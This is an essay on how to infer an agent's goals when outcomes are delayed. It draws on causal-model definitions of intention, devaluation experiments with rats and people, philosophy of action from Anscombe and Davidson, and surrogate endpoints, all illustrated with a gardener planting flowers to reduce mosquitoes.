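*Y* can contain several variables because people often act for several reasons. Suppose the effort of planting is worth −5 to the gardener, and the colour, a better squash crop and fewer mosquitoes are worth 4 each. Planting is then worth 12 − 5 = 7. If the decline in mosquitoes were certain whether or not she planted, not planting would be worth only 4, so she would still plant. If the better squash crop were certain too, not planting would be worth 8 and she would stop. Each of the three outcomes belongs to a pair that would make her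 stop if both were certain, so she intends all three. But an observer who told her only the council's news about mosquitoes would see her plant anyway, and might wrongly conclude that she didn't care about mosquitoes.

Keeping *Y* as small as possible excludes side effects, since adding Alice's car to the insurance money does not change Bob's mind. Keeping *w* small excludes luck. If a drought would have reduced the mosquitoes one summer anyway, guaranteeing the decline changes nothing, so *w* excludes that summer and the gardener does not intentionally cause that summer's decline.

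The definition includes the steps toward an outcome. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that has to get beans before it can fetch coffee. If it were certain to have the beans, it would skip that step, so it intends to get them. Likewise, a gardener who wanted fewer mosquitoes could do without the flowers if someone stocked the pond with plenty of dragonfly larvae. She therefore intends to produce larvae, although she wants them only to reduce the mosquitoes.

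### What the agent must believe

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. An actual cause is roughly something without which the outcome would not have happened, with allowances for cases like Suzy and Billy's rocks. The main step of the proof is that holding the outcome fixed makes no difference in circumstances where the alternative decision would have led to the same outcome, so a smaller *w* would leave those circumstances out.

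The phrase "in its own model" means that the gardener can't intend the decline if she has never heard that dragonflies eat mosquitoes, even if her flowers cause it. If she plants garlic in the false belief that it repels mosquitoes, then in her own model her decision causes a decline, so she can intend one that never comes. MEG gave her a score of zero in that case, and Wright's account also had trouble with it.

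The theorem also shows a difference from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, which distinguishes intending to influence a variable from intending to bring about a particular outcome of it. Ward and colleagues read the second notion as requiring the outcome to be the best one that could occur under the agent's policy, whether or not the agent can affect it. Their example is an algorithm that recommends videos and is rewarded when the user keeps watching. The best outcome for the algorithm is that the user falls asleep with the app running, which the algorithm can't influence. The earlier definition therefore implies that the algorithm intends the user to keep watching only when the user falls asleep. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends this only when its recommendations determine whether the user keeps watching, which seems right.

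### When behaviour reveals the intention

So far the definition depends on what the agent believes and wants, which puts it close to the fourth view, on which a goal is the agent's reason for acting. Ward and colleagues also offer a purely behavioural version. Let *M* be a causal model of the agent's actual surroundings, and let Γ be a function that gives the agent's policy for each way of changing *M*. The agent behaviourally intends the outcome of *O* if

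Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M* with *Y* held in *w* at the values it would take under π)

where *Y* and *w* are again as small as possible. An observer can apply this without knowing the agent's utility.

They prove that the two versions agree under two conditions. First, the agent must choose the best available policy after every possible change, which requires it to know about the change. Second, it must switch from its actual policy to the alternative whenever the alternative is at least as good. Someone who plants out of inertia, because the flowers are already in the shed, violates the second condition.

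They illustrate the behavioural version with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. An AI trained only on levels with the coin at the far right kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so the goal of getting the coin doesn't fully explain why it ran. Another AI, trained on levels with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had the coin.

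Changing only one outcome is difficult. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, translated French instructions for making an explosive into English. When the user named the explosive and added that they already knew how to make it, the model declined. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have revealed what the text was about, or changed how the model weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. The council's news could mislead an observer in the same way. If the gardener assumes that the council will spray insecticide, she may stop planting because she expects there to be no bees left for her squash.

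Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use a related test to decide what counts as an agent. Something passes if it would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe, so it isn't an agent. A thermostat fails too, since it would go on switching as before if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) likewise applies Ward and colleagues' definition to the design of an algorithm, by asking which outcomes were the reason for building it that way.

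### The agent has to find out

Kenton and colleagues describe a mouse on ice that chooses to go left or right and ends up going the way it chose 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so a mouse that chooses right gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If someone changes this so that the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, choosing right succeeds only 30% of the time. A mouse that wants cheese should then choose left, but it will do so only if it knows about the change.

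*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) formally distinguishes changes that occur before agents choose their policies from changes that occur afterwards, when it is too late to adapt. A test for goals needs the first kind of change. An agent that isn't told about the change can still discover it by trial and error if the change lasts, but delayed effects slow this learning because each trial takes at least as long as the effect takes to appear.

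Suppose that in the spring of year 1 someone else secretly releases the mosquito that dragonfly larvae can't catch. The flowers she plants that spring would have reduced mosquitoes in the summer of year 2, so she can't respond before the spring of year 3.

One bad summer would not persuade her, either. In the imaginary coin-toss experiment, mosquitoes declined in 60% of the planted gardens and 40% of the others. A summer without a decline is therefore 1.5 times (60/40) as likely if her flowers have stopped working as if they still work. If she was 90% sure that they worked, she would need six such summers in a row to think they had probably stopped. Since mosquitoes will still decline in 40% of summers for other reasons, it would take thirty summers on average. If flowers worked within a week and she planted some every week, thirty trials would take seven months.

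An observer who stayed for three years would therefore see her carry on planting. She would be responding reasonably to the evidence she had, but the observer might conclude that she didn't care about mosquitoes.

### The devaluation test

Making the outcome worthless is often quicker than breaking the link, because the agent doesn't need to learn anything new about what its actions do. Psychologists usually test animals this way. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes an early example by Adams and Dickinson (1981). Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet, sugar or grain, while the other kind arrived whether they pressed or not. The experimenters then took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate one kind, until they refused to eat it. When the lever came back, rats that refused the pellets it used to produce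 pressed it less than rats that refused the free ones.

The comparison with free pellets matters because illness alone might make any rat press less. The lever also produced nothing during the test. If it had delivered pellets, the rats might have stopped only because pressing now had an unpleasant result. Without pellets, they had to combine what they had learned about the lever with what they later learned about the food.

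Researchers say a rat has a habit if it keeps pressing a lever for food it would refuse to eat. On the usual interpretation, which Bouton (2021) explains in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, the rat's surroundings prompt the press directly, without any thought of the food. Researchers can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice had 45 minutes to drink a flavoured liquid before each test. Those with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking another.

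Habits tend to form with practice, but other factors matter too. Bouton reports that when rats press freely for long periods, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to produce a habit. In another experiment, rats could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone, and they were still sensitive to devaluation after more than 1,000 rewarded presses. The difference seems to be partly due to how predictable the food was. When every tone brought at least one pellet, the rats formed a habit, but when only half of the tones did, their pressing remained goal-directed.

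### What happens when the outcome is late

Urcelay and Jonkman (2019), in *Delayed rewards facilitate habit formation*, tested whether delay affects this sensitivity. They trained rats to press one lever in each of two settings. In one setting each press produced a pellet at once, and in the other it produced a pellet of a different flavour 20 seconds later. After six days, the rats ate their fill of one flavour and then could press without reward. They pressed less for that flavour if it had come immediately in training, but not if it had come after 20 seconds.

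In a second experiment, rats spent time in the training box just before each session, with no lever and no food. These rats did become sensitive to devaluation, even though their food still came after a 20-second delay. One explanation is that rats with delayed food partly credit the box with producing it. Spending time in the box without food would teach them that the box alone is not enough, so they would give more credit to the lever.

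Perez and Urcelay (2025), in *Delayed rewards weaken human goal-directed actions*, looked for the same effect in people, using a game about buying shares. Participants traded in two cities, using one key to buy shares in one company and another key to buy shares in a second. In one city a message confirmed each purchase at once, and in the other the message appeared five seconds later. Participants traded in each city for two periods of two minutes. The experimenters then announced that one company had crashed and the other was doing better, and asked participants to keep trading without any messages. Someone who bought shares for their value and knew which key bought which should have switched towards the better company in both cities.

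In the table, a low *p*-value in the last two columns is evidence that the news changed people's trading more in the city with immediate messages. The final column comes from an additional analysis that allowed people to differ in how they responded to delay and to the news.

| Experiment | Participants | Preregistered type of analysis | Additional analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, in the laboratory | 53 | *p* = 0.062, η² = 0.01 | *p* = 0.012 |
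| 2, online with students | 39 | *p* = 0.151, η² = 0.01 | *p* = 0.082 |
| 3, online with the public | 198 | *p* = 0.098, η² < 0.01 | *p* = 0.030 |
| All three combined | 290 | *p* = 0.018, η² = 0.02 | *p* = 0.002 |

In the combined data, people in the immediate city pressed more for the better company. The difference was about 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.1), measured on the square root of the number of presses. In the delayed city, the difference was only 0.1 (95% confidence interval −1.1 to 1.3).

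This evidence is suggestive rather than strong. The combined influence of delay and news accounted for only about 2% of the variation (η² = 0.02). Perez and Urcelay preregistered only the third experiment and chose its size to give a 90% chance of detecting the effect, but its planned analysis did not find one. Participants in that experiment also showed no overall preference for the better company (*p* = 0.724), so there was little sensitivity for delay to reduce. The clearer result, found in all three experiments, was that people pressed less often during training when messages came late.

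### A theory based on correlated rates

Perez and Dickinson's theory offers an explanation for these results. They propose that animals and people learn what an action does by tracking whether outcomes come faster when they act more often. Memory is divided into short samples of time, each holding a count of actions and a count of outcomes. If *bᵢ* and *rᵢ* are the counts in sample *i*, the agent computes the ordinary correlation between them:

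correlation = cov(*b*, *r*) / (*s_b* × *s_r*)

where *s_b* and *s_r* are the standard deviations of the two counts. The strength of goal-directed control is a weighted average of the latest correlation and earlier ones. A separate habit system strengthens actions that food closely follows, and the two systems together determine how often the agent acts.

A delay can hide the link between actions and outcomes by moving outcomes into a later sample. Suppose a rat presses a lever 4, 4, 0 and 0 times in four successive samples, and every press earns a pellet. If the pellets come immediately, their counts are also 4, 4, 0 and 0, and the correlation between presses and pellets is 1. If each pellet comes one sample later, the counts are 0, 4, 4 and 0, and the correlation is 0, although every press still produces food.

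In their simulations, Perez and Dickinson used 20 samples of 20 seconds each. With a 16-second delay, only presses in the first four seconds of a sample produce food within the same sample, and with delays of 32 or 64 seconds, none do. The simulated rats pressed less as the delay grew, and so did real rats in an experiment by Dickinson and colleagues (1992) that used the same three delays.

The theory also explains a result that doesn't involve delay. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing food, so pressing twice as fast produces twice as much. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, so above a certain speed, extra presses produce almost no extra food. Rats are more sensitive to devaluation on ratio schedules than on interval schedules, even when each press is equally likely to produce food on both. *Instrumental behavior in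 humans is sensitive to the correlation* reports that people also respond faster on ratio schedules when researchers match either the chance or the rate of reward between the two schedules.

Bouton notes, however, that few experiments had tested directly whether a weak correlation creates habits. Garr, Bushra and colleagues (2019), in *Goal-directed control on interval schedules does not depend on the action-outcome correlation*, tested this by giving groups of rats strong or weak correlations on interval schedules. In their first experiment, both groups were sensitive to devaluation. In the second, where food was scarcer, neither group was. The third experiment confirmed that reward density mattered. Rats on these schedules also became sensitive after long training, when one would expect a habit. In the fourth, sensitivity was greater and appeared sooner when the interval between rewards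 was fixed than when it was random.

These results count against correlation as the deciding factor, at least on interval schedules. Garr and colleagues suggest that the deciding factors may be how closely outcomes follow actions, how likely an action is to earn an outcome, and how uncertain the timing is. The role of uncertain timing fits the earlier calculation in which uncertainty about a delay weakened the evidence for a cause more than the delay's length did.

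The dispute is unresolved, but *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* argues that closeness in time may work by strengthening the correlation, which would reconcile the two accounts. In its first experiment, rats formed a habit when rewards were frequent but not when they were infrequent. This is the reverse of what Garr and colleagues found, though the rats with frequent rewards had also received far more food. On either account, a long delay should make it harder to learn from experience what an action does.

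### Whether a failed test shows a habit

Urcelay and Jonkman describe the rats whose food was delayed as having formed a habit. But a rat could also fail the devaluation test because it never properly learned that the lever produced that food. No longer wanting the food would then give it no reason to avoid the lever.

Their second experiment favours this explanation. Time in the empty box gave the rats no practice with the lever and didn't shorten the delay, but it could have helped them work out where the food came from. The rats in the first experiment also had only six days of training at each lever, and a delay usually makes rats press less, so they are unlikely to have practised more with the delayed lever than with the immediate one.

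The share-trading experiments raise the same doubt. In the second and third, Perez and Urcelay asked participants which key bought shares in which company and scored their answers out of 2. Guessing between the two companies for each key would give an average of 1. Participants averaged 1.24 for the city with immediate messages and 0.96 for the one with delayed messages. As a group, they did no better than guessing for the delayed city, so many of them may have wanted shares in the better company without knowing which key to press.

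If knowledge of the keys were the whole explanation, people with higher scores should have responded more to the news, but Perez and Urcelay did not find this. The score had only three possible values, though, so it may have missed a real relationship. Perez and Urcelay also acknowledge that people could press other keys during the five-second wait and so lose track of which press a message belonged to.

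The two explanations support different conclusions about the agent's goals. An agent that doesn't know its action leads to an outcome isn't acting for the sake of that outcome, which agrees with Ward and colleagues' theorem, but it may want the outcome very much and pursue it in other ways. An agent acting from habit may know exactly what its action leads to and may have started doing it for that reason. For example, a gardener who has planted every April for twenty years to keep mosquitoes away may plant again out of habit after the council has drained the pools.

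The observer can separate these cases by changing what the agent knows. If someone explains to the gardener what flowers do to mosquitoes, and she then responds to the council's news, she probably didn't know about the effect before. If she already knew and plants anyway, a habit or some other aim is more likely. According to Bouton's review, habits suppress goal-directed behaviour without erasing it. A change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can make a rat sensitive to devaluation again. The observer might therefore learn more from what the gardener plants after moving house.

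### Learners and planners

The agents in these experiments had to learn from experience what their actions did, and late effects are hard to learn that way. In *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*, Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich (2026) gave people choices that produced some information about their reward immediately and some later. All the money came at the end of the study, so both kinds of information should have counted equally, but people gave the immediate kind about twice as much weight. They did so even when they only watched someone else make the first 63 decisions.

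Some AI systems learn which actions earn reward without learning what those actions lead to. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that such a system might still count as intending an outcome, because training made its actions more likely when they led to that outcome, but concedes that this may stretch the idea of belief too far. On the view that a goal is what an agent would adjust to, it matters whether the system is still learning. Kenton and colleagues point out that a trained policy usually no longer changes, so it would act the same way even if its actions came to have different effects. They instead regard the training process as the agent, since it would have produced a different policy if actions had had different effects.

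A delay probably matters less to a planner who knows about it. Perez and Urcelay's participants heard about the crash from the experimenters but had to work out for themselves what the keys did. If the experimenters had also told them that the left key bought shares in the crashed company and that the message would take five seconds, they would probably have avoided that key as readily as one with an immediate message. Testing this would be useful because it would separate the effect of delay on learning from its effect on acting for a known outcome.

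The gardener who has read about the loosestrife ponds is a planner of this kind. She knows about the link from reading, and would never have discovered it by correlating her plantings with mosquitoes in 20-second samples. If the observer tells her in spring that the council will drain the pools and she believes it, she can change her plans that afternoon, fifteen months before the mosquitoes would have declined.

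The news has to reach her while she still has something to decide. An observer who arrives in June is too late to see whether she would have planted the flowers if she had heard the news first. But young flowers need watering, and if she wanted them only for the mosquitoes, she may let them wilt when she hears about the pools.

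## The view that a goal is the agent's reason for acting

Suppose we ask the gardener why she is planting flowers, and she truthfully answers that she wants fewer mosquitoes next summer. On the fourth view of goals, having fewer mosquitoes is her goal because it is her reason for planting at the time she plants. The number of mosquitoes next summer affects whether she achieves that goal, but not whether she has it.

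Delay is less of a problem for this view than for the others. An observer who leaves in autumn misses the result, but everything that makes the decline her goal was already present in spring. The difficulty is finding out what her reason was and explaining what it means to act for one reason when she had several.

### The question "Why?"

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. Someone who knocks over a cup because a noise startled her can give a cause but not a reason. The question also doesn't apply if the person didn't know she was doing the thing. A gardener who has never heard that dragonflies eat mosquitoes can only answer "Why are you getting rid of the mosquitoes?" by saying she didn't know she was.

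Anscombe's main example involves a delayed effect. A man pumps water into the tank that supplies a house, and someone has poisoned the source. The poison builds up in the body, and nobody notices its effects until it is too late for a cure (the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* reproduces part of the passage). The man moves his arm to work the pump, and works the pump to fill the tank. If he is a murderer, he fills the tank to poison the household. Each answer to "Why?" describes his action by a more distant result, and Anscombe counts the last of these as his intention in all the earlier steps.

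An employee who knew nothing about the poison would move his arm in the same way, and so would one who knew but didn't care and was only doing his job. For Anscombe, the second employee does not poison the household intentionally, so the deaths are a side effect, though he may well be to blame for them. The three men may pump in exactly the same way, and the deaths months later don't distinguish them either.

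Acting in order to produce a result also requires more than hoping for it. According to Anscombe, someone who does one thing so that another will happen must accept that "it won't happen, even if you do this" conflicts with that intention. If a neighbour convinces the gardener that flowers have no effect on mosquitoes, she can keep planting them, but not in order to reduce mosquitoes.

To illustrate an agent's knowledge of what she is doing, Anscombe describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys cheese and the detective writes "eggs", the detective's record is wrong. If the man's list has eggs on it and he buys cheese, the mistake is in what he bought. The gardener's intention is like the shopping list. If there are as many mosquitoes as ever next summer, her plan has failed, but an observer who attributed that plan to her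 was still right.

Anscombe held that people know what they are doing intentionally without having to observe it, much as they know where their limbs are. This is hard to accept when effects are delayed, since the gardener can't know in spring that she is reducing next summer's mosquitoes. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) discusses a similar case, in which someone tries to make ten carbon copies at once and can't tell whether it is working until he checks. If it works, he made ten copies intentionally. Speaks therefore prefers Kieran Setiya's weaker principle that anyone acting intentionally must be doing something she believes she is doing. The gardener meets this condition because she knows she is planting flowers.

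### The reason that made the difference

In *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection of papers from 1963 onwards, Davidson (2001) describes a reason for acting as a pair of attitudes. The agent has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, such as wanting to do whatever reduces mosquitoes, and believes that the action in question is of that kind.

Someone can have a desire and a belief that together support an action, do it, and still not act for that reason. A gardener may want fewer mosquitoes, know that flowers reduce them, and plant flowers only for their colour. According to Davidson, the reason she acted on is the one that caused her to act. Anscombe and many of her contemporaries denied that reasons are causes. Davidson replied that they then need another account of what "because" means in "she planted because she wanted fewer mosquitoes".

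The reason an agent has before acting can differ greatly from the result. In one of Davidson's examples, a man boards a plane marked "London" to get to London, England, but the plane is going to London, Ontario. An observer who inferred his goal from his arrival in Ontario would be wrong.

### Plans and the traces they leave

Davidson at first thought that intending to do something in the future would be easy to explain once he had explained acting for a reason. He later found it the hardest part, because someone may intend to build a squirrel house and never do anything about it.

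Michael Bratman gave such intentions the central role in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He treats them as parts of plans, which people adopt early and fill in as they go. *Una prospettiva sull'agency* (Ginocchietti, 2013) explains that Bratman regards planning and acting over extended periods as fundamental features of human agency.

A plan commits someone in ways that a desire does not. If the gardener decides in February to use flowers against next year's mosquitoes, she has to work out which flowers to buy and where to put them. She also has to turn down anything that would defeat the plan, and she won't keep reconsidering the decision unless something changes.

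An observer who leaves in autumn can therefore look for signs of the later steps.

| What happens before the observer leaves | A gardener who wants fewer mosquitoes next summer | A gardener who wants only the colour |
|---|---|---|
| In March, she has a free weekend before planting. | She counts mosquito larvae in nearby pools, to compare with next year. | She has no reason to count them. |
| In July, the reeds around the pond look untidy. | She leaves them, because dragonflies perch and lay eggs there. | She cuts them back. |
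| In September, a contractor offers to clear out the pond cheaply. | She refuses, because the work would remove the dragonfly larvae. | She accepts. |

The refusal is probably the best evidence of the three, because she gives up a bargain and gets nothing in return before next summer. If nine in ten gardeners with this aim would refuse, and only two in ten without it would, her refusal is 4.5 times as likely if she has the aim as if she doesn't. Preparations that would serve many plans, such as buying a spade, are weaker evidence.

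Plans can also change. If she loses interest in August and has the pond cleared in September, an observer might conclude that she never cared about mosquitoes, although she did when she planted.

*Disjunctivism about Intending* rejects the view that an intention is a plan-like state of mind, which it calls the "overwhelmingly predominant" view in philosophy. It proposes that acting with an intention to do something means either doing it intentionally or making some kind of failed attempt, and that the two have no state of intention in common. On this account, an observer in autumn could know that the gardener was acting with the intention of reducing mosquitoes, but not yet whether she was intentionally reducing them or making a failed attempt.

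### When an intention causes the outcome in the wrong way

If the reason someone acts on is the one that causes the action, it has to do so in the right way. When a reason causes a movement in the wrong way, philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson describes a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the movement they would have justified, but he doesn't let go intentionally.

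In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a nephew wants to kill his uncle to inherit a fortune. The idea agitates him so much that he drives too fast and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Davidson also repeats a case from Daniel Bennett in which a gunman shoots at a man and misses, but the shot frightens wild pigs, which stampede and kill the man.

The gunman did fire in order to kill, so an observer who attributes that goal to him is right, and the only doubt is whether the death counts as a success. The observer can make a more serious mistake in the other two cases. The climber wanted to be rid of the other man, and this desire caused his grip to loosen, which got rid of the man. An observer who knew all this might still attribute a goal to the loosening of his grip, which had none.

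Delay leaves more room for such chains. Suppose the gardener's flowers attract a photographer, who notices stagnant pools behind the fence and complains to the council, which drains them. The mosquitoes decline because she planted flowers to make them decline, but the dragonflies play no part. If the flowers had a 2% chance each month of starting such a chain, the chance of at least one in fifteen months would be 1 − 0.98^15, or about 26%. A bullet that takes a second to arrive leaves little time for one. Delay before the action matters too, since the nephew had his accident while he was still only thinking about the murder.

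Philosophers have tried several repairs. One, proposed by David Armstrong and discussed by Davidson, requires the causal chain to match the agent's practical reasoning at least roughly. This rules out the gunman's case, because he expected the trigger to fire the gun and the bullet to enter the victim's body, and his reasoning did not include the pigs. But it is hard to state a rule for how rough the match can be. Suppose moths came to the gardener's flowers, and bats came for the moths and ate the mosquitoes too. That might seem close enough to her plan, while the council's drainage does not. Plans for distant outcomes tend to be vague about the later steps, which makes such a rule even harder to state.

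Armstrong's condition also doesn't help with the climber, because his causal chain goes wrong between his mind and his hand. One could also require that his belief and desire first make him want to loosen his hold. But Davidson points out that this new want might also cause the movement in the wrong way.

*A Counterfactual View of Intention* (Compagno, 2024) quotes John Searle's diagnosis, which is partly that deviant cases lack "plannable regularity". Nobody could have planned on the pigs, for example. But a deviant chain can be regular. A nervous climber might lose his grip every time he had such a thought, and he still wouldn't be letting go on purpose unless he had learned to bring on the thought to make himself lose his grip.

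*Action, Deviance, and Guidance* presents Harry Frankfurt's alternative, that a movement is an action if the agent is in control of it, whatever caused it. This deals well with the climber, who couldn't control his hand. It doesn't distinguish the gunman's stampede from an accurate shot, because he has no control over a bullet once he has fired it. A gardener keeps more control than a gunman, since she can water the flowers, replace dead ones and protect the pond for months. A delay therefore gives her chances to keep events going as she planned, and an observer can learn her plan from what she corrects.

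Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action, though he continued to think that reasons are causes. Compagno sets deviant causal chains aside, arguing that a model of behaviour predicts better if it ignores freak cases. That is reasonable for an observer who wants to know why people generally plant flowers, but it doesn't help someone who has to judge the nephew.

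### Acting "in order to" in a causal model

Compagno's aim is to express "in order to" in the language of causal models. His example is a smoker who gets both pleasure and lung damage from cigarettes, knows about both, and smokes only for the pleasure. Smoking causes both effects, so a causal graph treats them alike. The difference appears in two further statements. If cigarettes stopped giving her pleasure, she would quit, and if they stopped damaging her lungs, she would not. Compagno's general form resembles the usual counterfactual for causes:

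- *A* causes *B*: if not *A*, then not *B*.
- Someone does *A* in order to get *B*: if not want(*B*), then not do(*A*).

Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, argue against representing the second statement by adding a variable for the smoker's intention, with an arrow to her smoking. For example, when someone turns on a heater to warm a room, the arrows form a loop if the temperature affects the intention, the intention affects the heater, and the heater affects the temperature. Ordinary causal graphs don't allow such loops. Compagno adds that a cause produces all its effects indiscriminately, while people aim at only some of the effects of what they do.

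Compagno and Zennaro instead use two copies of the causal model with the same background conditions. One copy represents what would have happened if nobody had intervened, and the other represents what the observer sees. They link the copies with a function:

*X*\* = *f*(*Y*)

Here *Y* is the outcome in the copy without the intervention, and *X*\* is the action in the copy the observer sees. The heater is on because the room would otherwise have been cold. Arrows run only from the first copy to the second, so there is no loop.

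These arguments don't refute Davidson. On his account, a desire and a belief about the future temperature cause the person to turn on the heater, and both exist before the room warms up, so there is no loop. Compagno and Zennaro accept that adding time steps removes the loop, but they want a method that also works on data without dates. The person can also want only warmth, even though the heater has other effects. Compagno is right that aiming at an effect differs from causing it, but an intention could still be a cause.

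The formal model provides two tests. The first checks whether the heating is on mainly in bad weather, which would suggest that someone is controlling it. This test would miss an agent who acts at random. In the second, the observer changes the effects one at a time to find out what the agent wants. In *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (2024), Compagno suggests barring some athletes from competitions to see whether they train less. An ordinary causal experiment would instead stop people from training and count their medals.

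Both tests are harder to use when effects are delayed. Compagno and Zennaro assume that the agent knows the causal structure and that background conditions hardly change while she acts. This is plausible for a heater, but the gardener can't know in spring whether next summer's mosquitoes would decline without her. If she plants every year to be safe, her planting doesn't vary with what would otherwise have happened, so the first test detects no goal.

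The second test can mislead when the effect in question is the delayed one. In Compagno's example the pleasure and the damage occur together, but real lung damage can take years to show. If someone secretly gave the smoker cigarettes that were just as pleasant but harmless, she would carry on smoking, but so would a person who wanted lung damage. As with the tests in the garden, the observer has to tell the smoker about the change. Even then, the observer has to check whether she smokes more or less. A smoker who limits herself to five cigarettes a day for the sake of her lungs might smoke more if she were told they were harmless, so her smoking depends on the damage even though she doesn't smoke in order to get it.

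### Checking what people say about their reasons

The main objection to this view is that observers can't see an agent's reasons, and the agent may misreport them. The man at the pump has an obvious motive to claim that he was only doing his job, and even honest people are sometimes mistaken about their reasons. Speaks regards self-deception as a case that Anscombe's account can't handle, because someone can act intentionally and be wrong about why.

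Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an example in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced their choice.

Nisbett and Wilson's study is good evidence that people misreport their reasons, but they could detect the error only because the choices showed a pattern. Reasons, like many causes, are hidden, but an observer can still test claims about them. People can also more easily be wrong about why they chose a pair of stockings than about the aim of a fifteen-month plan, which they have to keep in mind while choosing each step.

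An observer can allow for unreliable reports by asking how likely the same answer would be if it were false. Suppose 90% of gardeners who want fewer mosquitoes would say so, and 10% of the others would say it anyway. The gardener's answer then favours that aim by 9 to 1. If the council pays people to control mosquitoes, perhaps 60% of the others would say it, and her answer favours the aim by only 1.5 to 1. Her refusal to have the pond cleared favours it by 4.5 to 1, so multiplying the two ratios would give nearly 7 to 1, as long as she didn't refuse just to make her answer more convincing.

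It also matters when she is asked, because an explanation she gives after the mosquitoes decline might be an attempt to take credit, while one she gives in spring can't have been adjusted to fit the result. The man at the pump can explain himself at any time, but an observer can check whether he worked his usual hours or volunteered for extra shifts that week.

Sometimes two aims lead to nearly the same behaviour. A gardener who simply likes dragonflies would also leave the reeds alone and turn the contractor away. She probably wouldn't spend a weekend in March counting mosquito larvae, but for an observer who arrived in April, the gardener's own explanation might be the only way to tell the two aims apart before the following summer.

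## Whether early results can stand in for late ones

An observer who has to leave in autumn can still count the dragonfly larvae in the gardener's pond. The count might help predict whether her planting will reduce next summer's mosquitoes, and it might also be evidence that she is trying to reduce them. These uses are separate, because if a coin flip had decided whether she planted, the count would be just as useful for predicting mosquitoes but would not be evidence of her aims.

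Medical researchers and economists have long studied how to predict late results from early ones, since they often have to decide whether something works years before its main effects arrive. There is much less work on using early results as evidence of an agent's aim, but MacDermott and colleagues have proved a theorem about it, which requires nearly the same condition as predicting late results does.

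### Measurements that carry the whole effect

A surrogate has to do more than rise and fall with the later outcome it replaces. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, required that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. To make this checkable, Prentice proposed a condition, which in simplified form is

P(*Y* | *S*, *A*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

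where *A* is the action, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the late outcome. In the garden, ponds with equally many larvae would have to be equally likely to have fewer mosquitoes next summer, whether or not anyone planted flowers beside them. This holds if the larvae block every path between planting and mosquitoes.

The surrogate must also help to predict the outcome, and the action's effects on the surrogate must not cancel out. If flowers greatly increased the number of larvae in some ponds and greatly reduced it in others, the average number of mosquitoes might not change.

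Prentice's main example shows how hard the condition is to meet. Researchers who want to know whether screening prevents deaths from breast cancer might count advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. Their definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without such a cancer hardly ever die of the disease. It also has to be narrow enough that, once a woman has one, her chance of survival doesn't depend on whether she was screened. Changing the definition to meet one requirement makes the other harder to meet.

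A surrogate's validity also depends on the action. Blood pressure might replace heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but Prentice thinks it unlikely to be suitable for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. A count of dragonfly larvae would similarly be a poor way to judge a council's spraying programme. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) add that the condition is hard to verify and is equivalent to Prentice's own definition only when the outcomes are binary, such as alive or dead.

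### The surrogate index

A single measurement rarely carries an action's whole effect, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. They use two sets of data. One is an experiment, in which researchers know who received the action and what happened soon afterwards, but not the late outcome. The other consists of records that include both early and late outcomes, but not who received the action. The surrogate index is the average late outcome in the records for cases with particular early results:

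index(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*] in the records

Here *X* stands for facts from before the action, such as the depth of a pond. If a coin decided who received the action in the experiment, then

estimated effect on *Y* = average index with the action − average index without it

Suppose the records show that mosquitoes decline after 70% of autumns with many larvae and 30% of autumns with few. In an experiment, 75% of the planted ponds have many larvae by autumn, compared with 25% of the unplanted ones. The average index is 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60% for the planted ponds and 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40% for the others. The experimenters can therefore estimate, before summer, that planting raises the chance of a decline by 20 percentage points.

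The estimate is correct if three assumptions hold:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Within the experiment, among cases with the same *X*, who received the action is unrelated to the outcomes each case would have with and without it. A coin toss guarantees this.
- **Surrogacy.** The early results meet Prentice's condition, given *X*.
- **Comparability.** Cases with the same early results and the same *X* have the same distribution of late outcomes in the experiment and in the records.

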